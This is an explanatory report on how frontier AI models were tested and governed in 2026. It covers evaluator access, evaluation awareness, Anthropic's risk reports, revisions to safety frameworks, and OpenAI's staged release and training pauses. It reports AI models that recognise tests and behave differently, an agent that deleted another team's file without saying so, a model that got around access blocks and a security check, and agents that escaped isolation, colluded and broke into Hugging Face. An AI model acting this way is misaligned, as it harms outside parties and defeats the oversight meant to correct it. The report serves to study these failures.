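Versions of the same model can differ greatly in ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* compares an early internal checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview with the much stronger version that Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026. On Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, while GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Epoch AI thinks some people argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 partly because of confusion between the two versions.

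Developers can avoid this problem in their own tests by repeating them on the final version. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had published about testing their 2025 models. For biological and chemical risks, it recorded that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai ran their final tests on the version they released. It recorded no such statement for Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba, though they may still have tested the released version. The finding doesn't cover outside testers, who may have had a different version. For example, Anthropic ran its final tests on the released Sonnet 4.5, but the UK institute had tested an early snapshot.

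Like the 5.2 versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains. METR's work on Mythos 5.1 therefore doesn't show how effective Fable 5.1's safeguards are.

A longer testing window makes it more likely that the released model will differ from the one tested, because the developer has more time to change it. Splitting the window would help. A tester with 20 business days could spend 15 writing tests and fixing the scaffold on an early checkpoint, then 5 repeating those tests on the release candidate. If few outcomes change, most of the earlier work probably still applies. But if the developer has added a browser in the meantime, repeating the old tests isn't enough, because none of them attacked the model through a web page.

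### Three levels of access

Outside testers need suitable access as well as enough time and the right version. The EU Code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define it in detail, so Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: testers send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal, such as the system instructions and available tools | A minor update or a low-risk new model |
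| AL2 | Grey-box: testers can also fine-tune the model and see some of its internal signals | Substantial, such as tool settings and how the developer ran its own tests | A large jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: testers can inspect and change the model's internal calculations | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and the design of the scaffold | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the evaluation |

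Among the lower levels of access, black-box access can include a helpful-only model and the ability to switch off filters, and grey-box access can include the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. If a model picks the dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question 70% of the time, a tester who sees only the answers would have to ask 100 times to estimate that rate to within about 9 percentage points. A tester who can see the probabilities could read it from a single request, if the model answers without reasoning first. Seeing the probabilities saves much less time when the model has to complete a long task with tools.

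White-box access lets testers look for abilities and tendencies that don't appear in the answers they see. Charnock and colleagues stress that one kind of access can't simply replace another. Hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into a model may be very hard to find from its answers, even for a tester who knows all about the training data. Full internal reports are of little use to a tester who has three days to read them and run the tests.

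It's harder to decide which level an update needs. GPT-6.2 Astra showed that a small change in version number doesn't always mean a small change in risk. A new tool, such as a browser, is also easy to class as a minor update. At AL1, the tester would learn that the product has a browser, but this doesn't replace attacking the complete product, as CAISI did with ChatGPT agent.

### Models that suspect a test

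Even with the final version and plenty of time, testers may see behaviour that customers won't. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. The model may say so in its answer or reasoning, or the recognition may appear only in its internal signals. A model could behave well because it recognises the test, and less well in ordinary use. Apollo raised this concern about Sonnet 4.5, whose low deception rates might have reflected honesty or an ability to spot tests.

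In a hypothetical example, a model exceeds its permissions in 1% of tasks when it suspects a test and 10% when it doesn't. It suspects a test in 96% of test tasks but only 10% of real ones. It would therefore exceed its permissions in about 1.4% of test tasks and 9.1% of real ones. Testers could look separately at the test tasks in which the model didn't suspect a test, but a test of 1,000 tasks would contain only 40 of these. Four failures among 40 tasks are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 24%.

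The 96% in this example is a real figure. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Testers can therefore no longer assume that the model takes test scenarios to be real.

The figure doesn't show that the model was certain, or that it would have acted differently in real use. A model can mention that it might be in a test and then ignore the possibility. The figure also needs to be compared with ordinary work. If Mythos 5.2 considered the same possibility in nearly all its real tasks, the suspicion would not distinguish tests from real use, and good behaviour in tests would be better evidence of how it behaves in deployment. If it rarely did so, the test results would be less reliable.

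Anthropic came closer to measuring the effect of evaluation awareness on behaviour. An investigator reviewed transcripts from an automated audit using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal signals. A judge model then scored each transcript for evaluation awareness from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a specific choice the model made. According to cheema, 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

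cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is a serious gap, because a 43% rate would matter little if the choices were about wording and a great deal if they were about obeying a restriction. Testers could narrow it by making the same scenario more or less realistic and comparing the outcomes. Anthropic's stated aim is for Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it's being tested, and this comparison would measure how close it comes.

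In a July 2026 cyber evaluation by the UK institute, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations and found that the model often decided, for unsound reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model believes it is in a simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model believes this.

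Testers may also find it harder to detect when a model suspects it is being tested. They often look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected. If a future model mentions tests less often, it might be less suspicious, or it might be writing down less of its reasoning.

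### Why developers limit access

Developers release models so often that a four-week test takes up much of the time between versions. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and announced Mythos 5.2 on November 9, ten weeks later. A test of 20 business days would have taken 40% of that interval. Outside testers can work while the developer finishes the model, but then they test an early checkpoint.

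Access also carries security risks. Charnock and colleagues note that someone who sees a model's token probabilities may be able to infer details of its design. A tester given a model that doesn't refuse requests could use it to plan a cyberattack, and one who works for several developers could carry ideas from one to another. Companies can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, giving testers temporary accounts and recording what they do, or having them work on site. Setting up and supervising these arrangements takes staff time, which a company may not have just before a launch.

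OpenAI has given testers more than one version of several models. SecureBio assessed two checkpoints of GPT-5.5, and GPT-4o's red teamers had snapshots from different stages of its training and safety work. Microsoft's red team spent several weeks testing multiple checkpoints of the main GPT-5 reasoning model, with more than 70 experts, though miclchen points out that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor. Repeated access lets a tester reuse its software and concentrate on what has changed.

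The best argument for a short test is that many new versions differ little from models that outsiders have already examined. A week may be enough to repeat a good set of tests and look for surprises. But small changes add up, so a new version should be compared with the last one that testers examined thoroughly. If each of the earlier tests also lasted a week, there may be no such version.

### Continuing access and tests after release

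Some of these problems come from limiting outside scrutiny to the last weeks before a launch. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends giving evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. The assessments would be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear way to escalate urgent concerns.

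Evaluators with this access wouldn't have to start from scratch at each release, and they could see changes they couldn't detect by querying the model. METR's study of how much AI speeds up research inside Anthropic, published in November 2026, drew on much more internal information than METR's release tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that METR estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times, possibly as much as 3. However, GovAI's proposal concentrates on how developers use AI internally. Its three priority areas are monitoring of internal agents, those agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment, so it wouldn't necessarily cover a new browser for customers.

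After a model is released, outside testers need no special permission, and they test the version customers have. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on December 1, 2026, covers 17 benchmarks and has 78 model reports. Gray Swan writes the tests, runs each new release on them and publishes every result. It keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, and draws attacks from its public red-teaming competitions.

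*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

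| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%. A single scenario could therefore account for the whole gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, but not for the score of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios. The tracker is good evidence of large differences between models but weak evidence about the order of those near the top.

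Because the test items are private, outsiders also can't check whether a scenario is fair, and the developer of a closed model still receives each item when Gray Swan runs it. Coverage is uneven. In early December, GPT-6.2 Astra had 16 results and Gemini 4 Neon had 8. The cheating test covered 20 models, while the tests of chemical and biological safeguards covered 54. Gray Swan tests models after release, so customers may already have encountered a problem by the time a result appears. It also tests them with their safeguards on, so a low rate of successful attacks doesn't show what a model could do without them.

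Tests after release can therefore correct a developer's claims, but the developer still has to make a decision about the most severe dangers before launch. They suit harms that a developer can stop by restricting or withdrawing a product. The furniture shop could use the tracker's prompt-injection results to choose a model, but it would still have to red-team its own assistant.

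## Periodic risk reports replace fixed triggers, 2026

On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the compute trigger the company had introduced in 2023. Until then, a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated enhancements had required a comprehensive assessment. Version 3.0 also replaced the six-month trigger with a risk report, published every three to six months, that covers Anthropic's models together and isn't tied to any release.

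The format grew out of earlier documents, including a May 2025 report on Anthropic's safeguards that the company calls a "proto-Risk Report". When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 that November, it promised a report on sabotage risk for every later model that was clearly more capable. It explained that ruling out a dangerous level of research ability was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

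By July 2026, Anthropic had revised the new policy four times. The rules below come from version 3.4, which took effect on July 8.

### What a risk report covers

Each report describes Anthropic's models and practices on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. It includes every model publicly available on that date. It also includes models that only Anthropic's staff use if the company has determined that their risks significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. The relevant risks are misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) and the automation of research. The report always includes internal models that do large-scale, fully autonomous research.

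The old assessment determined whether a model was far enough below a capability threshold. A risk report assesses how much risk remains once safeguards are in place, and whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic must describe its evidence about each covered model's abilities and behaviour, the safeguards it uses and how well they work. It must also report notable departures from the safeguards in the previous report, such as switching off a filter, even if no model has changed.

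Thresholds still exist, but they are hard to define. Models cross the threshold for automated AI research if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years of progress in one. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain from computation and better algorithms together, a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain. Anthropic has clarified this definition twice since February. Version 3.4 specified that the threshold isn't crossed if AI only offsets a slowdown that has other causes.

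Anthropic's experts draft the report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any plans that depend on it can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must explicitly approve it only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose.

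At least 200 employees receive the full report, while the public gets a version in which Anthropic discloses each redaction. A full external review is compulsory only if Anthropic has concluded that a covered model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions remove information that an outside safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The Trust approves the reviewer, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The Trust can request a review in other cases, but it had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

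### Analyses between reports

Two situations require Anthropic to publish an analysis of a single model without waiting for the next report.

| | Public model | Internal model |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic must have determined | The model is significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks Anthropic has publicly analysed | The model could pose misalignment or automated-research risks significantly greater than those of every such model |
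| Deadline | When Anthropic deploys the model | Within 30 days of that determination |

In April 2026, Anthropic published a separate risk analysis of Claude Mythos Preview. It examined whether the model could misuse its access inside an organisation, for instance by altering the results of safety research.

The old rule added up small capability increases over several releases. Version 3.4 instead compares a public model with any model whose risks Anthropic has analysed in public, including in a system card. If every system card contains such an analysis, the baseline rises with each release, and a series of small increases might never produce a "significantly more capable" model. Each model would still have its own system card, but no rule would require anyone to assess the accumulated change until the next risk report, which would cover all the models.

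Adding a browser to an existing public model doesn't meet either condition, since the rule for public products applies to deploying a model. The next risk report would cover the browser if it affected one of the catastrophic risks. The rule for internal models depends on risk rather than ability, so a model given much wider permissions inside the company could arguably qualify without becoming more capable.

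### Anthropic's reasons

The original policy relied on if-then commitments, under which a model that reached a certain level of ability would need stronger safeguards. Anthropic hoped that crossing a threshold would also persuade other companies and governments to act. By 2026, it had concluded that thresholds set in advance were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected.

Anthropic's main example was biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so those tests were no longer strong evidence that the risk was low, but they didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that developers have stronger models by the time the studies end.

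Anthropic also thought that some future safeguards would be beyond any single company. It cited RAND, a research organisation, which had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic therefore separated the measures it plans to take regardless of its competitors from those it recommends for the whole industry. It decided against defining the higher safeguards in a way that made them easy to meet, because it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

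These are serious reasons to stop promising a unilateral pause, but they don't explain why the compute trigger was removed. A company can test its own model after a fourfold increase in compute whatever its competitors do. The argument about ambiguity comes closer to explaining the removal. If quick tests no longer give clear answers, requiring more of them has little value, and a slower report on both abilities and safeguards may be more useful. When Anthropic introduced the coverage date, it said it wanted the reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay applicable for several months.

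The change may have made little practical difference while progress was steady. At the average pace Anthropic once estimated for 2018 to 2024, a fourfold rise took about five months if post-training enhancements count and seven if they don't, so the compute and time triggers would have come close together. The compute trigger mattered most for a sudden jump between deadlines. Such a jump now leads to an early analysis only if Anthropic calls it significant.

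### Judgement and timing

Version 3.4 gives no number for "significantly", so Anthropic decides when the word applies. Under the first version of the policy, Anthropic could report that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Nobody could identify such a lapse under version 3.4, because the rule takes effect only once Anthropic makes that decision.

The old compute rule was not very transparent either. Outsiders generally didn't know a model's effective compute, so they could check only the calendar rule, which survives in another form. Anthropic also has checks on its judgement, including confidential channels for staff to report violations and a roughly annual third-party review. That review covers whether Anthropic followed its process, not whether it reached the right conclusion.

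More broadly, outsiders have little to check a company's conclusion against. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that others can clearly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Replacing "significantly" with a number would make it clear when Anthropic has to publish an analysis, but wouldn't make the analysis easier to verify.

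Another weakness is that a new model could be in use for about seven months before a risk report covers it. If Anthropic releases a model the day after a coverage date, the report for that date can come out 30 days later, and the next one up to six months after that. The post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the coverage date of the August 2026 report fell before the release of Opus 5, so readers had to look elsewhere for information about that model.

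Anthropic answers that system cards accompany releases and risk reports serve a different purpose. This works if the system card is good enough to support the release decision by itself. If it isn't, and the analysis that Anthropic considers more thorough comes months later, customers will have had the model during the months when a better assessment might have prevented harm.

### A loosened promise

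Version 2.2 committed Anthropic to pausing training in some circumstances if it lacked the required security. Version 3.4 makes the commitment to delay depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay if it can't yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained and it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them or wait until it can. It may also pause in other cases.

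Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticised Anthropic for, among other things, abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who defended the change as necessary flexibility. Amodei also pointed to costly steps the company had taken for safety, such as strict biological filters and support for California's law.

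A promise to stop regardless of competitors might have become impossible for Anthropic to keep, or so damaging that the company would have broken it. But a flexible promise is less useful for predicting what the company will do, and Anthropic's record of voluntary sacrifices can't fully replace a rule that applies even when the sacrifice is unusually large.

### How visible the changes were

Readers also need to know when a promise has changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public safety frameworks of twelve developers, including nine versions of Anthropic's policy, up to version 3.4. Seven had published more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, such as a promise to test at a certain time or share results with outsiders.

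A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, strength or consequences, who had to act, or what the developer would disclose. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Zhu excluded xAI, which had published no account of its revisions, leaving 392 changes in eight pairs.

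| Was the change visible in the developer's account? | Share of 392 changes |
|---|---|
| Yes, including its direction | 36% |
| Partly: the account mentioned the commitment or its general type, but not what happened to it | 34% |
| No | 30% |

Developers did not fully identify 64% of the changes, including 30% that they did not mention even partially. Anthropic only partially mentioned dropping its compute trigger. Its announcement gave the new schedule of three to six months but did not state that the fourfold rule had been removed. In the same revision, Anthropic also removed, without saying so, a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

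Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. This figure excludes 173 newly added commitments. If each addition counted as a strengthening, that share would fall to about 48%, so the 75% doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall. But new commitments don't necessarily make up for lost ones, since a company can add several easy promises while dropping a demanding one.

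On the strict count, developers failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient count, the rates were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Developers mentioned the general subject of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but were less likely to make the direction of the change clear. Zhu doesn't infer that they meant to hide anything. The staff who write a changelog may describe the new measures they care about.

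The study's main limitation is that AI models did most of the coding. A Claude model made the first pass. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 entries individually and accepted the rest after a spot check. Further model runs disputed 249 entries, which Zhu re-examined. No other person coded the data, and every model used came from Anthropic, one of the companies in the study.

The re-examination lowered the strict figure only slightly, from 67% to 64%, but cut the lenient figure from 53% to 30%. On a sample of 50 entries, two other Claude models produced strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's coding. The finding that accounts leave out much of the detail therefore looks fairly reliable. The distinction between a partial mention and no mention depends much more on how the coder reads the rules.

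A marked-up copy showing every edit solves much of the problem. Anthropic has published these copies for five revisions, but not for the rewrite of February 2026. Zhu traced the small revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found that the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries did not fully identify two of them. California requires a large developer to justify a material change to its framework within 30 days, and the EU Code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Zhu recommends a list of every changed commitment, which neither California nor the EU Code requires.

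### Fewer fixed numbers at other developers

By 2025, Google DeepMind had replaced its fixed testing intervals with early-warning tests, while Microsoft had a six-month limit. The later changes Zhu documents affect different parts of the frameworks, but several replaced a number with a judgement.

| Framework | What the rule governs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | When to assess models | Fourfold effective compute or six months | A report every three to six months |
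| Naver, 2026 | When to assess models | Every quarter, or sooner if performance rises sixfold | Before launch, with evaluations afterwards |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | When automated research becomes dangerous | AI progress accelerates substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | AI progress accelerates substantially compared with historical rates |
| xAI, June 2026 | What risk is acceptable | A model lies less than half of the time on MASK, a test of honesty | A general criterion for each risk, with a safety margin |
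| Meta, 2026 | What follows from a "high" risk result | No release | Release if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | How often to reconsider the framework | Every six months | Every twelve months |

Naver's change is the closest parallel to Anthropic's. Naver has dropped its old rule, which Stelling and colleagues had scored at 90% for testing frequency. A launch is a sensible time to test, but a new scaffold or a better attack can appear at any time afterwards, so the frequency of later evaluations matters a great deal.

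A qualitative criterion for each risk could be stricter than xAI's old numeric one, which would have accepted a model that lied in 49% of cases on one benchmark. That rate is also little evidence of whether the model could help with a cyberattack. But outsiders could check the old figure by running the benchmark, and they can't check the new criterion without knowing how xAI applies it. Google DeepMind's old threshold also gave readers a specific rate of progress to debate. Now two people can agree on how fast AI is progressing and still disagree about whether it has reached the threshold.

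Meta's old rule treated a dangerous ability as a reason not to release a model, while its new one allows strong evidence about safeguards to outweigh that finding. This resembles Anthropic's move from thresholds to remaining risk. It also makes the quality of red teaming much more important, because a mistaken belief that a filter works can now lead directly to a release.

### The August 2026 report and METR's reviews

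Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August shows how much judgement such a report involves. The company published it on August 14 with a coverage date of July 15, the longest gap the policy allows. The misalignment section mainly covers Mythos 5 and "Model 2", an internal model that Anthropic had no plans to release. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

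The section's argument has eight claims. Anthropic argues, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that monitoring and other controls would probably limit a failure. It considers it "very unlikely" that the models have severe misalignment that is both unknown and present across most situations. Four weaker arguments support this judgement: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, a review of how Anthropic trained the covered models, and tests of the models themselves.

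Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one only if they don't all fail for the same reason. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, the tests of the current models and some of the reassuring experience with earlier models are both weaker evidence.

A periodic report can also reveal problems that a compute trigger would miss. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in the August report that the filters had been off for these chats over eleven months. Tests for new abilities would not have found this, because the failure was in a safeguard.

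METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

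METR's reasons for agreeing matter more than the agreement itself. If a system is safe because it can't do much damage, each new capability weakens the safety argument, and developers were adding capabilities every few months. An argument based on reliable monitoring could last longer. Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as "relatively lightweight" and worked only from the internal version of the report, so they could judge Anthropic's reasoning but not independently check the data behind it.

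METR had much more access when it assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but said the models might plausibly have already crossed their early-warning threshold. METR had been more critical of the first risk report. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* for February found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

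Disagreement about whether models have crossed a threshold matters in practice under version 3.4, because whether Anthropic must seek a full external review depends partly on how Anthropic itself answers a similar question. METR reviewed these reports although no such duty applied, but its two reviews of the August report appeared about ten and twelve weeks after publication. By then Anthropic had released a newer model, Mythos 5.1, on September 1, which neither review assessed.

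## Staged release, monitoring and pauses after failures, 2026

Risk reports appear only every few months, so developers release models in stages to stop one that starts to misbehave soon after release. They give a new system to a few people, watch what it does, and widen access if nothing goes wrong. In 2026, failures in limited use and in internal tests led OpenAI to start its review earlier. Its 2025 framework required safeguards before the release of a dangerous model, but required them during development only for models at the highest capability level. By autumn 2026, OpenAI had added a compulsory test before staff could use its strongest model widely, and it wanted written safety evidence before large training runs could continue.

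### A model built for long tasks

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work on one problem by itself for very long periods. The model had already disproved a conjecture in geometry, and OpenAI was allowing limited, monitored use inside the company.

Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this model often kept trying and looked for ways around it. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only in the company's chat. The model instead followed the public benchmark's instructions to post results on a public site, and got past a block on outside access to do so. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem, and it openly described the steps it was taking to avoid a security check.

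OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour. Many controls on AI agents also check one action at a time, so they can miss a harmful sequence of individually acceptable steps. The furniture shop's assistant is allowed to look up an order, change a delivery address and issue a refund, but doing all three for someone other than the customer would help that person steal.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that the model got worse at remembering instructions as a task went on, so it trained the model to retain them. It also built a monitor that follows each session from start to finish, pauses it when the model seems to be getting around a limit, and alerts the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false. Users also got a better view of what the model had done.

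### What the replay showed

OpenAI then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious case of the model getting around the safeguards.

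This is encouraging but weak evidence. As OpenAI notes in a footnote, the model doesn't always repeat the same action, because its output varies and the reconstruction is imperfect. If the model behaves well on the second run, the monitor has nothing to catch. Suppose testers recreate 20 situations, the model misbehaves again in 12, and the monitor catches all 12. At 95% confidence, the monitor could still miss up to about 22% of such actions. OpenAI published no counts, so readers can't do this calculation for the real replay.

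OpenAI had also designed the safeguards with these failures in mind, so the replay couldn't show how they would handle a new kind of failure. And the severity ratings depend on whether attempted damage counts. In one missed case, which is minor if only actual damage counts, the model issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out.

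A developer can test a monitor more cleanly by running it on recordings of the original sessions, which contain exactly the actions it should catch. But a recording can't show what the model would do after the monitor interrupts it, and a persistent model may try something else. Testers therefore need both recordings and live runs, along with situations the developer didn't use to build the monitor.

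### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published its account of the long-task model on July 20, 2026. The same day, its investigators linked unusual activity on its research network to a break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had been running difficult cybersecurity tests on several models. An internal research model that it never meant to release caused most of the damage.

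The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They found ways to exchange messages, get online and divide up the work, and they searched other companies' systems for the answers to their test. From July 10 they broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained credentials and some private data. OpenAI's own customers weren't affected. Some agents recognised that this was wrong and refused to take part, while others raised the same doubts but continued after another agent told them to go ahead.

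The test encouraged this persistence. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Most agents had already found an answer by cheating, but they believed the grader would also check their method. It didn't, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores. OpenAI now wants its training to reward models for recognising an impossible task and stopping.

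Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In late May, a team there saw agents reach the internet. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. On July 4, the agents caused an outage. The security team repaired the flaws it knew about and the tests resumed, but the leaders handling the outage didn't understand what the agents had been doing. By July 8, the agents were online again. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

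The safeguards that protect customers were also missing from these tests, and OpenAI's monitors weren't running on them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked the surrounding infrastructure during this test, and found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could cut the rate more than 100-fold. There are good reasons to test a model without safeguards, as explained earlier, but testers then have to rely on isolation and monitoring.

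OpenAI calculates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI had improved that monitor using what it learned from the incident, so the result shows that the monitor can recognise this attack but not how well it would detect future ones.

### Pauses in training

OpenAI responded by stopping some of its work, and it stopped more when a new model, Astra, turned out to be unusually good at cyberattacks.

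| What OpenAI paused in 2026 | Reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of the long-task model | Unwanted behaviour that tests had missed | Limited access returned several weeks before July 20 |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face incident | Resumed after two weeks |
| A large training run for later versions of Astra | Stricter requirements for security and alignment | Restarted on August 28 |
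| Internal work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | Signs of a Critical cyber capability, August 7 | Resumed as each part met the rules |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent reached an outside chatbot on September 20 | Resumed on October 1 |

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the delay may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. The pauses were short, and OpenAI decided both when to start them and when it had done enough to end them. Still, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes great expense and delays to research while teams moved their work into better-protected environments.

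OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, argues that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI treats a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument that a risk is acceptable, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, as a long-term aim. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news account of the guidelines, a second team member looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. If someone discovers a new flaw that undermines the case, the company must be ready to pause every run that depends on it.

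The veto makes it easier for one worried person to stop a run, but all the reviewers work for OpenAI, and anyone who uses the veto delays colleagues' work.

### Astra's rating and safeguards

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a Critical cyber capability in Astra. Critical is the top level in its Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI defines it much as it defines the third tier for cyberattacks in its Frontier Governance Framework.

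By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws, but the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In separate work led by experts, Astra found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

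OpenAI released Astra anyway, because it judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough. The safeguards had to deal with people misusing Astra and with Astra acting outside its instructions.

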